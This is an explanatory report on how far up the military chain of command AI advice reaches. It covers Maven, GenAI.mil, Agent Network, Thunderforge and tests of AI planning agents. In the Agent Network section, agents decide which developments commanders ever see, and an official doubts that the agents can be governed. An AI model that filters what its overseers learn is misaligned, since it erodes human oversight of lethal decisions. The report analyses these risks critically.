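# How far up the military chain of command AI advice should go

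## What do commanders at each level decide, and who advises them?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help commanders gather information, draft plans and choose between them. Early systems did narrow tasks, such as finding vehicles in drone footage. Newer ones answer questions and write planning documents for headquarters that direct whole campaigns. In an April 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article, *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, the journalist James O'Donnell asked how high up the decision chain this technology should go.

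Some very senior headquarters already have AI tools. Each US combatant command is responsible for all US forces in a region or for a worldwide function. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 all of these commands held licences for Maven Smart System, an AI platform that grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition effort. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury. These facts don't establish how much the software influences a senior commander's own decisions, which depends on what those decisions are and how officers reach them.

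### One operation at five levels

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, commanders fight battles and engagements. At the operational level, they arrange those fights into a campaign. At the strategic level, leaders choose the war's goals and the resources they will commit to it. An echelon, by contrast, is a level in the military hierarchy, such as a brigade or a corps. Echelons match the three levels of decision only loosely, since a corps may fight one large battle or run a campaign.

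Suppose an invading army has seized part of a US ally's territory and stopped behind a river. A US brigade, a few thousand soldiers under a colonel, has orders to cross. Its commander decides which of two sites to cross at, which battalion goes first and when the artillery opens fire. The brigade is part of a division, which is part of a corps with tens of thousands of soldiers. The corps commander decides which division crosses first, who gets the scarce bridging equipment and when to commit the reserve.

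The combatant commander has to judge whether the river is the right place to fight. He or she might pin the enemy there and put the main effort into a landing on the coast, while watching a hostile neighbour that could join the war. In the defence ministry (the Pentagon in the US), the minister decides what the campaign may use, including which ships to move from another region and how many missiles to keep for a different war. The head of government decides whether to fight and for what aim, whether troops may cross the enemy's border, and on what terms to stop.

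| Echelon | Time to decide | Main information | Stakes | Room to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | A day or two to plan, minutes once fighting starts | Ground, enemy positions, fuel, ammunition | The brigade's soldiers and civilians near the river | The brigade can halt or switch sites, at a cost in lives |
| Corps | Days | Reports from several divisions, enemy reserves, supply routes | The battle | A reserve already in the fight is hard to pull out |
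| Combatant command | Days to weeks, after years of advance planning | Intelligence from the whole region, allies' positions | The campaign, and whether the war spreads | Partial, because enemies and allies react to each move |
| Defence ministry | Weeks or months, days in a crisis | Worldwide readiness, stocks, rival threats | The ability to fight anywhere else | Slow: ships can sail back, but new missiles take years |
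| Head of government | Months, or minutes | Foreign leaders' intentions, diplomacy, law, public opinion | War or peace, perhaps national survival | Often none without the enemy's consent |

Commanders at higher ranks don't always have more time to decide. A government may debate for months whether to enter a war and later have minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. Rank more consistently affects how hard a decision is to reverse. A failed river crossing kills people, but the corps can absorb the loss and try elsewhere. A head of government who has ordered an invasion can order a withdrawal, but the other state may keep fighting.

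Commanders at the operational level, in the middle of the table, are especially interested in AI. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes this to their need to combine a great deal of information quickly. A separate literature covers the head of government's decisions, in the bottom row. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) examines AI's influence on whether and when a state goes to war. Its authors already see this influence in an early form and expect it to grow.

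### How a staff turns information into a choice

Commanders at these echelons rely on a staff of officers who gather information, prepare options and write orders. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) uses fuel to illustrate how a staff officer turns a fact into a recommendation. The officer notes that a brigade has 200,000 gallons on hand and concludes that it can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The officer then recommends asking the higher headquarters for 400,000 more gallons and setting a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel fails to arrive.

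The military decision-making process is the Army's standard seven-step method for getting from a mission to an order. It involves this kind of reasoning throughout, over hundreds of facts.

1. **Receipt of mission.** The staff learns of the task, collects maps and orders, divides up the time and warns subordinate units.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff studies the higher headquarters' order, the enemy and the ground, and works out what the unit must do and with what.
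3. **Course of action development.** Planners devise one or more courses of action, each a possible plan for carrying out the mission.
4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff war-games each plan, playing through the enemy's likely reactions.
5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff weighs the plans against set criteria, often in a decision matrix.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
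7. **Orders production, dissemination and transition.** The staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

The commander gives guidance early and chooses a plan at the sixth step. By then the staff has discarded most of the possible plans. A major who frames the problem in step two, or a program that drafts the options in step three, has already narrowed the choice that the commander formally makes. Assumptions can also narrow it. The Army lets planners treat an assumption as fact if it is likely to be true and they cannot continue planning without it. It also warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that proves wrong.

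Real staffs are less orderly than the list suggests. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, describes how a US division splits the work among three cells, one for the current fight, one for the next and one for later fights. Some division headquarters have more than 580 authorised posts, yet the cell for later fights has nine and the cell for the next fight has five. Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days for the full process. In exercises, Army trainers typically saw plans go from development straight to targeting, without a war game to test them. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports from the Army's training centres that staffs do better when they have practised the process beforehand.

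Much of the pressure comes from the rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. If the corps in the river operation learns of its mission nine days ahead, it can use three days. Its divisions can then use two of the remaining six days, and their brigades can use 32 hours of the remaining four days. Each echelon gets two-thirds as much planning time as the one above it. Early warning orders ease this by letting lower headquarters start before the higher plan is complete.

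Senior commanders wait on staff work too. To plan a day of air strikes, US planners work on a 72-hour cycle, matching targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that a strike comes three or four days after a headquarters gives its guidance, even when everything works. One of them saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A few aircraft on alert can hit urgent targets sooner, but they cannot hit dozens of targets that a combatant commander has suddenly made a priority. By speeding up the staff's planning, AI could change what a very senior officer can order without giving that officer any advice.

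### Command, control and the software

Armies have long distinguished deciding from supporting a decision. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, defines command as the authority to direct forces and the responsibility that comes with it, both of which belong to a person. Control includes collecting, processing, displaying and passing on information, and staffs and machines can do much of it. Under mission command, a commander may delegate authority by telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, but still answers for what they do with it.

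AI enters on the control side. In the broad sense, an AI decision support system is software that uses AI to organise information, predict or recommend, while a person formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set a stricter test and require six functions. The system must:

- ingest data of many kinds and keep them in one up-to-date knowledge base;
- generate insights to suit each user's role;
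- enable users to build their own displays and reports;
- automate steps that carry out a decision, such as formatting and sending orders;
- share its knowledge base with other authorised users;
- interface directly with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype data.

A chatbot in a browser window fails this test because it has no live feed of the battlefield and no link to the artillery. It can still influence a general who asks it a question, so the broad sense is safer for judging advice.

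Many of the newer products contain a language model, an AI trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. An AI agent is a language model that has a goal, tools and permissions, and carries out several steps without a prompt for each. For example, a language model might summarise the reports on the two crossing sites, while an agent might fetch the reports, request fresh drone images, compare the sites and draft the order.

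An autonomous weapon differs from an AI adviser because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, and that debating "AI" in general hides this. A drone might mistake a bus for a tank, whereas a planning tool can recognise everything correctly and still mislead by how it frames the options. The rules also differ. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

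Decision-support software can be closer to an autonomous weapon than the definitions suggest. When a person approves a target, Maven automatically sends the target data and firing order to an artillery unit. This is called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a step before it takes effect. If an army removed that approval, the software and the gun together would come close to an autonomous weapon. The term "human in the loop" also doesn't specify how long the person has to decide or what other evidence they see.

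### Rank and depth

O'Donnell's question is about the echelon at which a decision is made. People often confuse this with a second scale, how much the AI contributes to the decision. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts proposed uses into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and notes that vendors' products often cross these categories. A finer scale has five steps. In the case of the brigade's fuel, software can retrieve the report of 200,000 gallons, describe the fuel position across the whole force, predict that the brigade will run dry in 24 hours, recommend asking for 400,000 gallons more, or act by sending the request itself.

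The risk of using AI in a military decision depends on how much the AI does, not only on the rank of the person deciding. Suppose the head of government's adviser asks a language model to find the clause in a defence treaty that obliges the country to help its ally. The decision is very grave, but the adviser can check the answer against the treaty in a minute. Suppose also that an agent with the brigade at the river reassigns guns and sends firing orders as new targets appear. These decisions are at the level of a colonel or captain, but a mistake can kill people before anyone has checked it. A rule that banned AI only for senior leaders would forbid the first use and allow the second.

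Depth is also an imperfect measure of danger. A summary can leave out the only dissenting intelligence report, and a leader who never sees the report has no reason to look for it. Predictions vary even more. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list outputs of both kinds under the single function "generate". For a corps artillery officer, the system suggests which units can best engage a threat, which depends mostly on range and ammunition. For a combatant commander, it identifies unusual behaviour by an adversary and suggests how to deter it, which requires judging what the adversary wants.

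As information moves up the chain of command, reports can also stop mentioning that it came from AI. Suppose a brigade's software predicts that the enemy battalion across the river will withdraw within two days. The corps staff writes the withdrawal into its plan as an assumption, and the combatant command then reports to the capital that the enemy line is weakening. A minister who has never used an AI system, and may have banned them from the office, then makes a decision based partly on an AI prediction without knowing it.

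## How did military AI move from recognising images to advising headquarters?

The software that could make such a prediction is recent. In 2017 the Pentagon's best-known AI effort did little more than find objects in video. By mid-2026 the Pentagon was introducing agents that present options to combatant commanders. Newer systems incorporated the older ones, so a program that drafts advice for a general may still depend on one that finds trucks in a picture.

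### Finding objects in drone video

Project Maven began in 2017 because the US was collecting more footage than its analysts could review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever looked at the footage. Satellites made the shortage of analysts worse. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

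Maven's developers trained computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures. The models drew a labelled box around anything they recognised in a video, such as a vehicle. An analyst then checked the label and tried to work out who was in the vehicle, and a commander decided whether to attack. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

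*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, dates the first use of Maven's models in combat to December 2017. That month they went to Iraq and Syria, and to an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Much of this history comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*.

Image recognition alone could change what a commander did. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, though it could not tell who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which killed two people and left a third without an arm. The survivor told the broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers driving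 home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

The US still classifies the number of strikes that Maven aided in those years. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose after the US introduced the software in Somalia, and reports finding no evidence that the software reduced it. The timing alone can't show that Maven caused the rise, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

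### Joining the map to the weapons

The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software, can combine drone footage with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. By 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources. Previously, analysts went from one disconnected system to another, sometimes carrying printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

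The system shows a single live map and ranks ways to strike what appears on it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a yellow box marks a possible target. The user selects it, and an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons within reach. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this on eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. People still confirm the label, choose the target and give the order, but the software has gone from describing the battlefield to recommending what to do about it.

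The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

Both cells' only job was to find and process urgent targets before the chance to hit them passed. One did this in a war and the other in an exercise, and neither chose a campaign's aims or the order of its battles. The comparison is of how many people each needed to reach a similar standard. It is therefore good evidence that software can shrink a corps's targeting staff, but it is little help in judging advice to the corps commander on when to commit the reserve. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting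 without loss of rigour or judgement, but its figures cover only speed and staffing.

Language models then expanded what Maven could produce. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to classified networks, where few commercial models were available. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Analysts can't check a statement about intent against an image, as they can when a vision model marks a truck.

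An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures again measure speed, not whether the courses of action were any good.

### Chatbots for intelligence and staff work

O'Donnell's April 2025 article described a trial with a unit at sea. Two Marines who had spent much of the previous year deployed in the Pacific used a chatbot similar to ChatGPT to search intelligence for threats to their unit. The chatbot took in material such as foreign news reports and produced translations, summaries and draft reports. The Marines had to check the sources and decide what to pass on. Their unit had about 2,500 people under a colonel, which puts the trial at roughly the level of a small brigade.

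Eight months later, in December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent an email to the workforce announcing GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models. Joint Base San Antonio reported that the site opened with a version of Google's Gemini that could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but below the level of secret. Users type questions or upload documents and get text back, and they are responsible for how they use it.

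ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, attributes Claude's absence to a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted terms that would prevent the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal.

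Officials' figures for the number of users don't agree. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had about 80,000 users of generative AI before the GenAI.mil site launched. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Department of War itself counted 1.6 million people who had used the site in its first six months, so Michael was probably also counting everyone who had ever used it. In September his deputy James Mazol put that total at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel. He said about half a million of them used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). In the same week, another top official said the site had had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than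 2 million users in one week*). More people can't have used the site in one week than had ever used it, so either the officials counted differently or one of them was wrong.

None of these figures gives the users' ranks, so a clerk counts the same as a general's chief planner. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the team helping units adopt the platform has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, which is one clue to the users' echelon. Classification restricts senior use, because a theatre war plan cannot go on an unclassified website. Mazol said the department would put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks too, which would make them available for the work that senior staffs do.

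### Agents that build options

GenAI.mil soon let its users build agents as well as ask questions. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* invited all 3 million personnel to create their own by describing the job in ordinary language. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that personnel made more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. By mid-April they had used them in 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. The average was about eleven sessions per agent, so many were probably experiments or tools for one person.

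Some of the most popular agents do the staff work described earlier. They take in documents and draft after-action reports or staff estimates of what an operation would require. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. These agents were also approved only for unclassified work, but they can still affect a plan because a commander's staff builds courses of action on its estimates.

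Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is meant for commanders themselves. Stanley's office leads it in partnership with the combatant commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

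The release states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. People therefore still choose among options, which is the sixth step of the Army's planning process, but the agents do much of what comes before it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, a user starts the process by picking a detection on the map. Agent Network starts it by flagging a development and attaching possible responses, so a commander may never hear of developments it doesn't flag. The release promises testing and oversight during development and fielding, but gives no results.

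Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reported doubts from outside the programme. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, and so must fail at tasks that need more. This limit matters less for an agent that can work for longer or pass a calculation to an ordinary program. Supervising the agents looks like a harder problem. An intelligence-security official at the Pentagon, who has no direct part in Agent Network, said that keeping track of how every agent was performing was a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

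### How high the systems reach in late 2026

Maven started with analysts and raid commanders and has since spread upward. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to take it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. By March 2026 the military used it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS also lists the Joint Staff among Maven's users. The Joint Staff supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's principal military adviser.

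Maven has also spread to more users and services. It had a little over 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). On 25 November, Harper reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026) that the Coast Guard was pursuing it too.

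On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. Feinberg justified the order by pointing to a larger project to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across the services and with allies. Stanley's office says the project runs "from the edge to the boardroom", and it explicitly covers the tactical, operational and strategic levels. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the project and had not set concrete goals for it.

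A senior headquarters may have the software and still use it mainly for tactical work, though officials have described some wider uses. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting across the Pentagon. Thunderforge, a separate project, is meant to help combatant commands write plans. In September Stanley said of tactical uses, "We're really good at that." He was less confident about tracing supplies back to the factory so that the department could prepare today for a war of 90 or 180 days, which is close to the defence minister's problem in the river example.

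A shortage of computing power also slows AI's move up the chain of command. The most senior decisions depend heavily on classified data, and Mazol said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on such data. He was asking Congress to pay for secure data centres.

### What officials have confirmed about AI in the Iran war

Officials have confirmed that Maven supported Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Mazol said the number of users doubled after the operation began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to CSIS, the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven.

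These statements don't specify what the AI did for each target. Maven might have found the target, ranked the weapons for it, or only displayed it on a map long after analysts had chosen it. The total of 13,000 could include all three cases, and it can't be used to determine what part AI played, if any, in the strike on a school in Minab in southern Iran. Neither Stanley nor Mazol said that Maven advised Central Command's commander on how to shape the campaign.

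The evidence that the military used Claude in the operation is weaker. Kane and Chaudhry state it as fact, but CSIS attributes it to press reports, along with the use of Claude through a Palantir system in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports are plausible, because CSIS found that Anthropic's models had supplied Maven's language functions until then, and Michael has said on the record that the department relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch others on in its classified systems. But Claude could have been summarising documents or drafting courses of action in Maven, and officials' public statements don't establish which it did or whether anything it wrote reached a general.

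### Ukraine, Israel, China and NATO

Ukraine uses AI mostly at the bottom of the hierarchy. Its Delta system, like Maven, puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map, and image recognition helps find Russian vehicles in drone video. Higher headquarters can see the map too, but the typical user is a brigade or battalion looking for a target to hit within the next hour.

Israel's best-known systems serve intelligence officers and the staffs that approve individual targets. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing unnamed Israeli officers, reported that a program called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military replied that the software only helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that they verify each target independently. Both accounts concern tactical decisions,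 but those decisions had a larger effect than that level suggests, because thousands of quick approvals can determine what a whole campaign is like.

Most public evidence about China concerns research. The most senior example is a simulated commander that takes the place of a top joint-operations officer in laboratory war games. This is evidence of an ambition to use AI at the operational level, not of its use in a working headquarters.

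NATO comes closest to the American pattern. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, whose headquarters in Belgium is responsible for all the alliance's military operations. That puts the system one step below NATO's political leaders, at about the level of a US combatant command. NATO can give all its headquarters the same picture, but each national government still decides what its own troops may do. A recommendation that reaches the top of the military structure may therefore still need the agreement of 32 governments.

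## How does an AI planning system work, and how well does it plan when tested?

In 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory described COA-GPT, an early public example of an AI planning system. They gave a version of GPT-4 a mission, some military doctrine and a map, and it drafted courses of action within seconds. A person could comment on a draft and have the model revise it. The researchers tested the plans in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II, where COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than programs that had learned by trial and error.

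Thunderforge applies the same cycle of drafting, comment and simulation to much more senior headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 and gave the contract to the software company Scale AI. The first users were to be the combatant commands for the Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the unit expected Thunderforge to support campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. In the river operation, it would help the combatant commander choose between attacking at the river and landing on the coast.

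Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) calls Thunderforge a prototype that the two commands are testing. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) still described the planning agents as under development and testing.

### From documents to a brief

The software first splits its source documents into labelled pieces and indexes them, because a corps order, with its annexes, maps and the relevant manuals, can contain more text than a language model handles well at once. When a user asks about bridging equipment, the software retrieves the passages on bridges.

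The next stage is mission analysis. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design for this and the later stages but doesn't test it. In this design, a language model extracts the tasks that higher headquarters has assigned and infers others that the unit must do to accomplish them. If headquarters orders the brigade to seize the far bank of the river, the model might add that the brigade must first clear mines from the approach road.

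Meanwhile, other software in the design maps the enemy. It takes a template of how the enemy usually deploys, overlays it on the real terrain, then corrects it with sightings from drones and other sensors. If doctrine predicts an artillery battery that no sensor has found, a generative model estimates where the battery is, perhaps behind a hill, and marks it with a dashed line. Observed units get a solid line.

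Developers usually divide this work among several agents. One agent may handle intelligence and receive only the intelligence annex, while another handles supply and a coordinating agent combines their results. This keeps irrelevant text away from each agent and makes its work easier to inspect, but it can also hide connections between annexes. An intelligence agent that never receives the supply annex cannot detect that the enemy's likely counterattack would cut the brigade's only fuel route.

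A model then drafts the options. Park and colleagues give the example of a battalion that must take a hill and a road. They argue that current AI can generate every feasible option if it is given the routes, the enemy's positions and the available friendly forces. They also say that real cases are much more complex, especially for larger units. It is hard to see what "every option" would mean for a combatant commander, who might attack, land on the coast, blockade a port or wait for an ally.

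Simulators then test the options. Thunderforge has three layers: a screen where planners type requests in ordinary language, agents that call other programs and interpret the results, and the simulators. Scale AI brought in Microsoft to supply language models and the defence company Anduril for modelling and simulation. One of the first simulators in the system is SAFE-SiM, which comes from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and can model a mission from the seabed to space faster than real time.

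Automated simulation is probably the most useful part of the design. Military simulators normally need specialist analysts and can take days to run, and Scale AI writes that simulation is often the first step planners drop in a crisis. That fits what Army trainers saw in exercises, where plans went to targeting without a war game. In Thunderforge, agents set up a simulation, run it, report on the results, then change some of the variables and run it again. Scale AI talks of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of variations.

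Finally, an agent assembles the results into a brief, and the planners choose what to take to the commander.

### Choices the commander does not see

Before the brief arrives, and out of the commander's sight, someone has chosen which documents to load and a model has filled gaps in the enemy map. If the agent that writes the brief drops the distinction between dashed (estimated) and solid (observed) lines, the commander will mistake an estimated artillery battery for one that a drone has seen.

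The scoring criteria matter just as much. Park and colleagues would compare plans by their chance of success, their expected losses and the reliability of the estimates. Somebody must decide how much each counts. Suppose the brigade can cross the river in the north or in the south, and the system gives each plan marks out of 10. The northern crossing is more likely to succeed, but more soldiers would die.

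| Plan | Success | Low losses | Score if success counts for 80% | Score if success counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern crossing | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Southern crossing | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The recommendation changes between the last two columns even though the river and the enemy stay the same. A programmer may have set the weights months earlier as a default. Human staffs also use weights in their decision matrices, but a colonel can ask the major who chose them why soldiers' lives count for a fifth of the score. Software could display the weights and let the commander change them. Park and colleagues want the system to explain how it reached each result and at which phase a plan gains or loses.

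The simulated enemy's behaviour is another hidden choice. The design tests each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action, but a plan that succeeds against that may fail badly against a less likely one, such as a counterattack from the neighbouring country.

Running more simulations doesn't correct a simulator's false assumptions. Ten thousand runs that assume dry riverbanks are all wrong if the banks are mud. Searching for the highest-scoring plan can make the problem worse, because the search favours whichever plan gains most from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator underestimates how much mud slows vehicles, the highest-scoring plan will tend to send a lot of vehicles through it.

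Simulations also leave out more at higher echelons. Park and colleagues explain that a model of a company or battalion can represent each weapon separately. The operational level covers too large an area for that, so the simulation divides the terrain into hexagons or squares and gives each unit a single number for its combat power. That number may be adequate for comparing two advances, but it omits whether a division's soldiers are exhausted or an ally's brigade has orders not to cross the border. Park and colleagues propose no system for strategy, because strategy also involves diplomacy and politics.

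### How errors accumulate

Every stage relies on the stages before it. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps, from reading the order to writing the timetable, and each step comes out right 98 per cent of the time if the earlier ones were right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. About one plan in three would therefore contain an error, and with 40 steps more than half would.

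Checking each step can make the whole plan much more likely to be right. If a check after each step catches and corrects half of the errors, each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 82 per cent of the time. If the checks catch and correct nine errors in ten, the whole plan is right about 96 per cent of the time.

These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and some errors are harmless. They also assume that a check won't miss an error for the same reason the system made it. A second language model given the same faulty summary will probably approve it. It is safer to compare a movement time with the output of a route-planning program, or an assumption with the original intelligence report. Checking only at the end is weaker, because a reviewer who sees only the finished brief can find contradictions in it but can't tell that a fact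 was lost at the third step.

Scale AI accepts much of this in its July 2026 paper, writing that developers must test agents across whole workflows, including with missing or falsified inputs. It also warns of "wrong influence", meaning recommendations that cut deliberation short or draw attention to the wrong thing. A test that only counts correct answers would not detect these effects.

### Fourteen students against two

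*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compares a human staff with a small team using AI agents. Weist and Kepley ran the comparison at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, where Weist teaches and Kepley was a student. It covered only mission analysis, the second of the seven steps in the Army's planning process.

Fourteen students did the analysis by the usual methods with minimal help from AI. Two others built agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform. One agent received the whole scenario, the commander's guidance and the Army's manuals, and listed tasks, assumptions, shortages and risks. An intelligence agent received only the main order, its intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. Another agent combined their work into a timeline, a mission statement and suggested criteria for comparing courses of action. The two students later added an agent to write the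 slides. The agents ran on equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their instructions.

The human staff took about five hours, although the times listed in the article (four and a half hours for analysis and half an hour each for slides and rehearsal) add up to five and a half. The pair with agents took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. If everyone worked throughout, that is about 70 hours of labour for the staff and four for the pair.

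Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's brief as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent if they left out the slides that relied heavily on graphics. The intelligence section scored only 30 per cent because its agent could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but could not draw them on a map. Leaving out the graphics favours the AI, because a commander planning a river crossing needs to see where the enemy is in relation to the river.

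The brief also lacked some elements, including risk assessments, which the paper attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. The agent that wrote the slides had no access to the original scenario, so it could not have checked it for what was missing.

The scoring method makes the percentages hard to interpret. A score of 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human staff's products, so an AI brief that repeated the students' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's mission and problem statements were clearer than the students', so some of the 40 per cent shortfall may reflect improvements. They don't say who scored the products or what checklist they used.

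The experiment was also a single trial with one team on each side. Another 14 students might have needed four hours or seven, and another pair might have spent a day getting the agents to work. The result is decent evidence that two people with agents can quickly produce a plausible written mission analysis. The experiment stopped before course of action development, so it didn't test whether a plan built on that analysis would have worked.

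### Donovan at the Army War College

The Army War College, which prepares officers for senior posts, tried AI on problems much higher up the chain of command. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long secret war game in late May 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system that runs language models on classified networks. When players asked for movement times, Donovan gave a plausible number instead of calculating one. It was poor at geography and could not recall earlier work unless users managed its memory.

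These faults matter a great deal to a headquarters that has to move divisions across a theatre. Donovan did not improve because the contract paid for licences but not for further development. Wilcox and Pfaff concluded that generative AI in its current form was poorly suited to helping senior leaders think about strategy. Thunderforge, from the same company as Donovan, leaves such calculations to simulators, which should help with the arithmetic.

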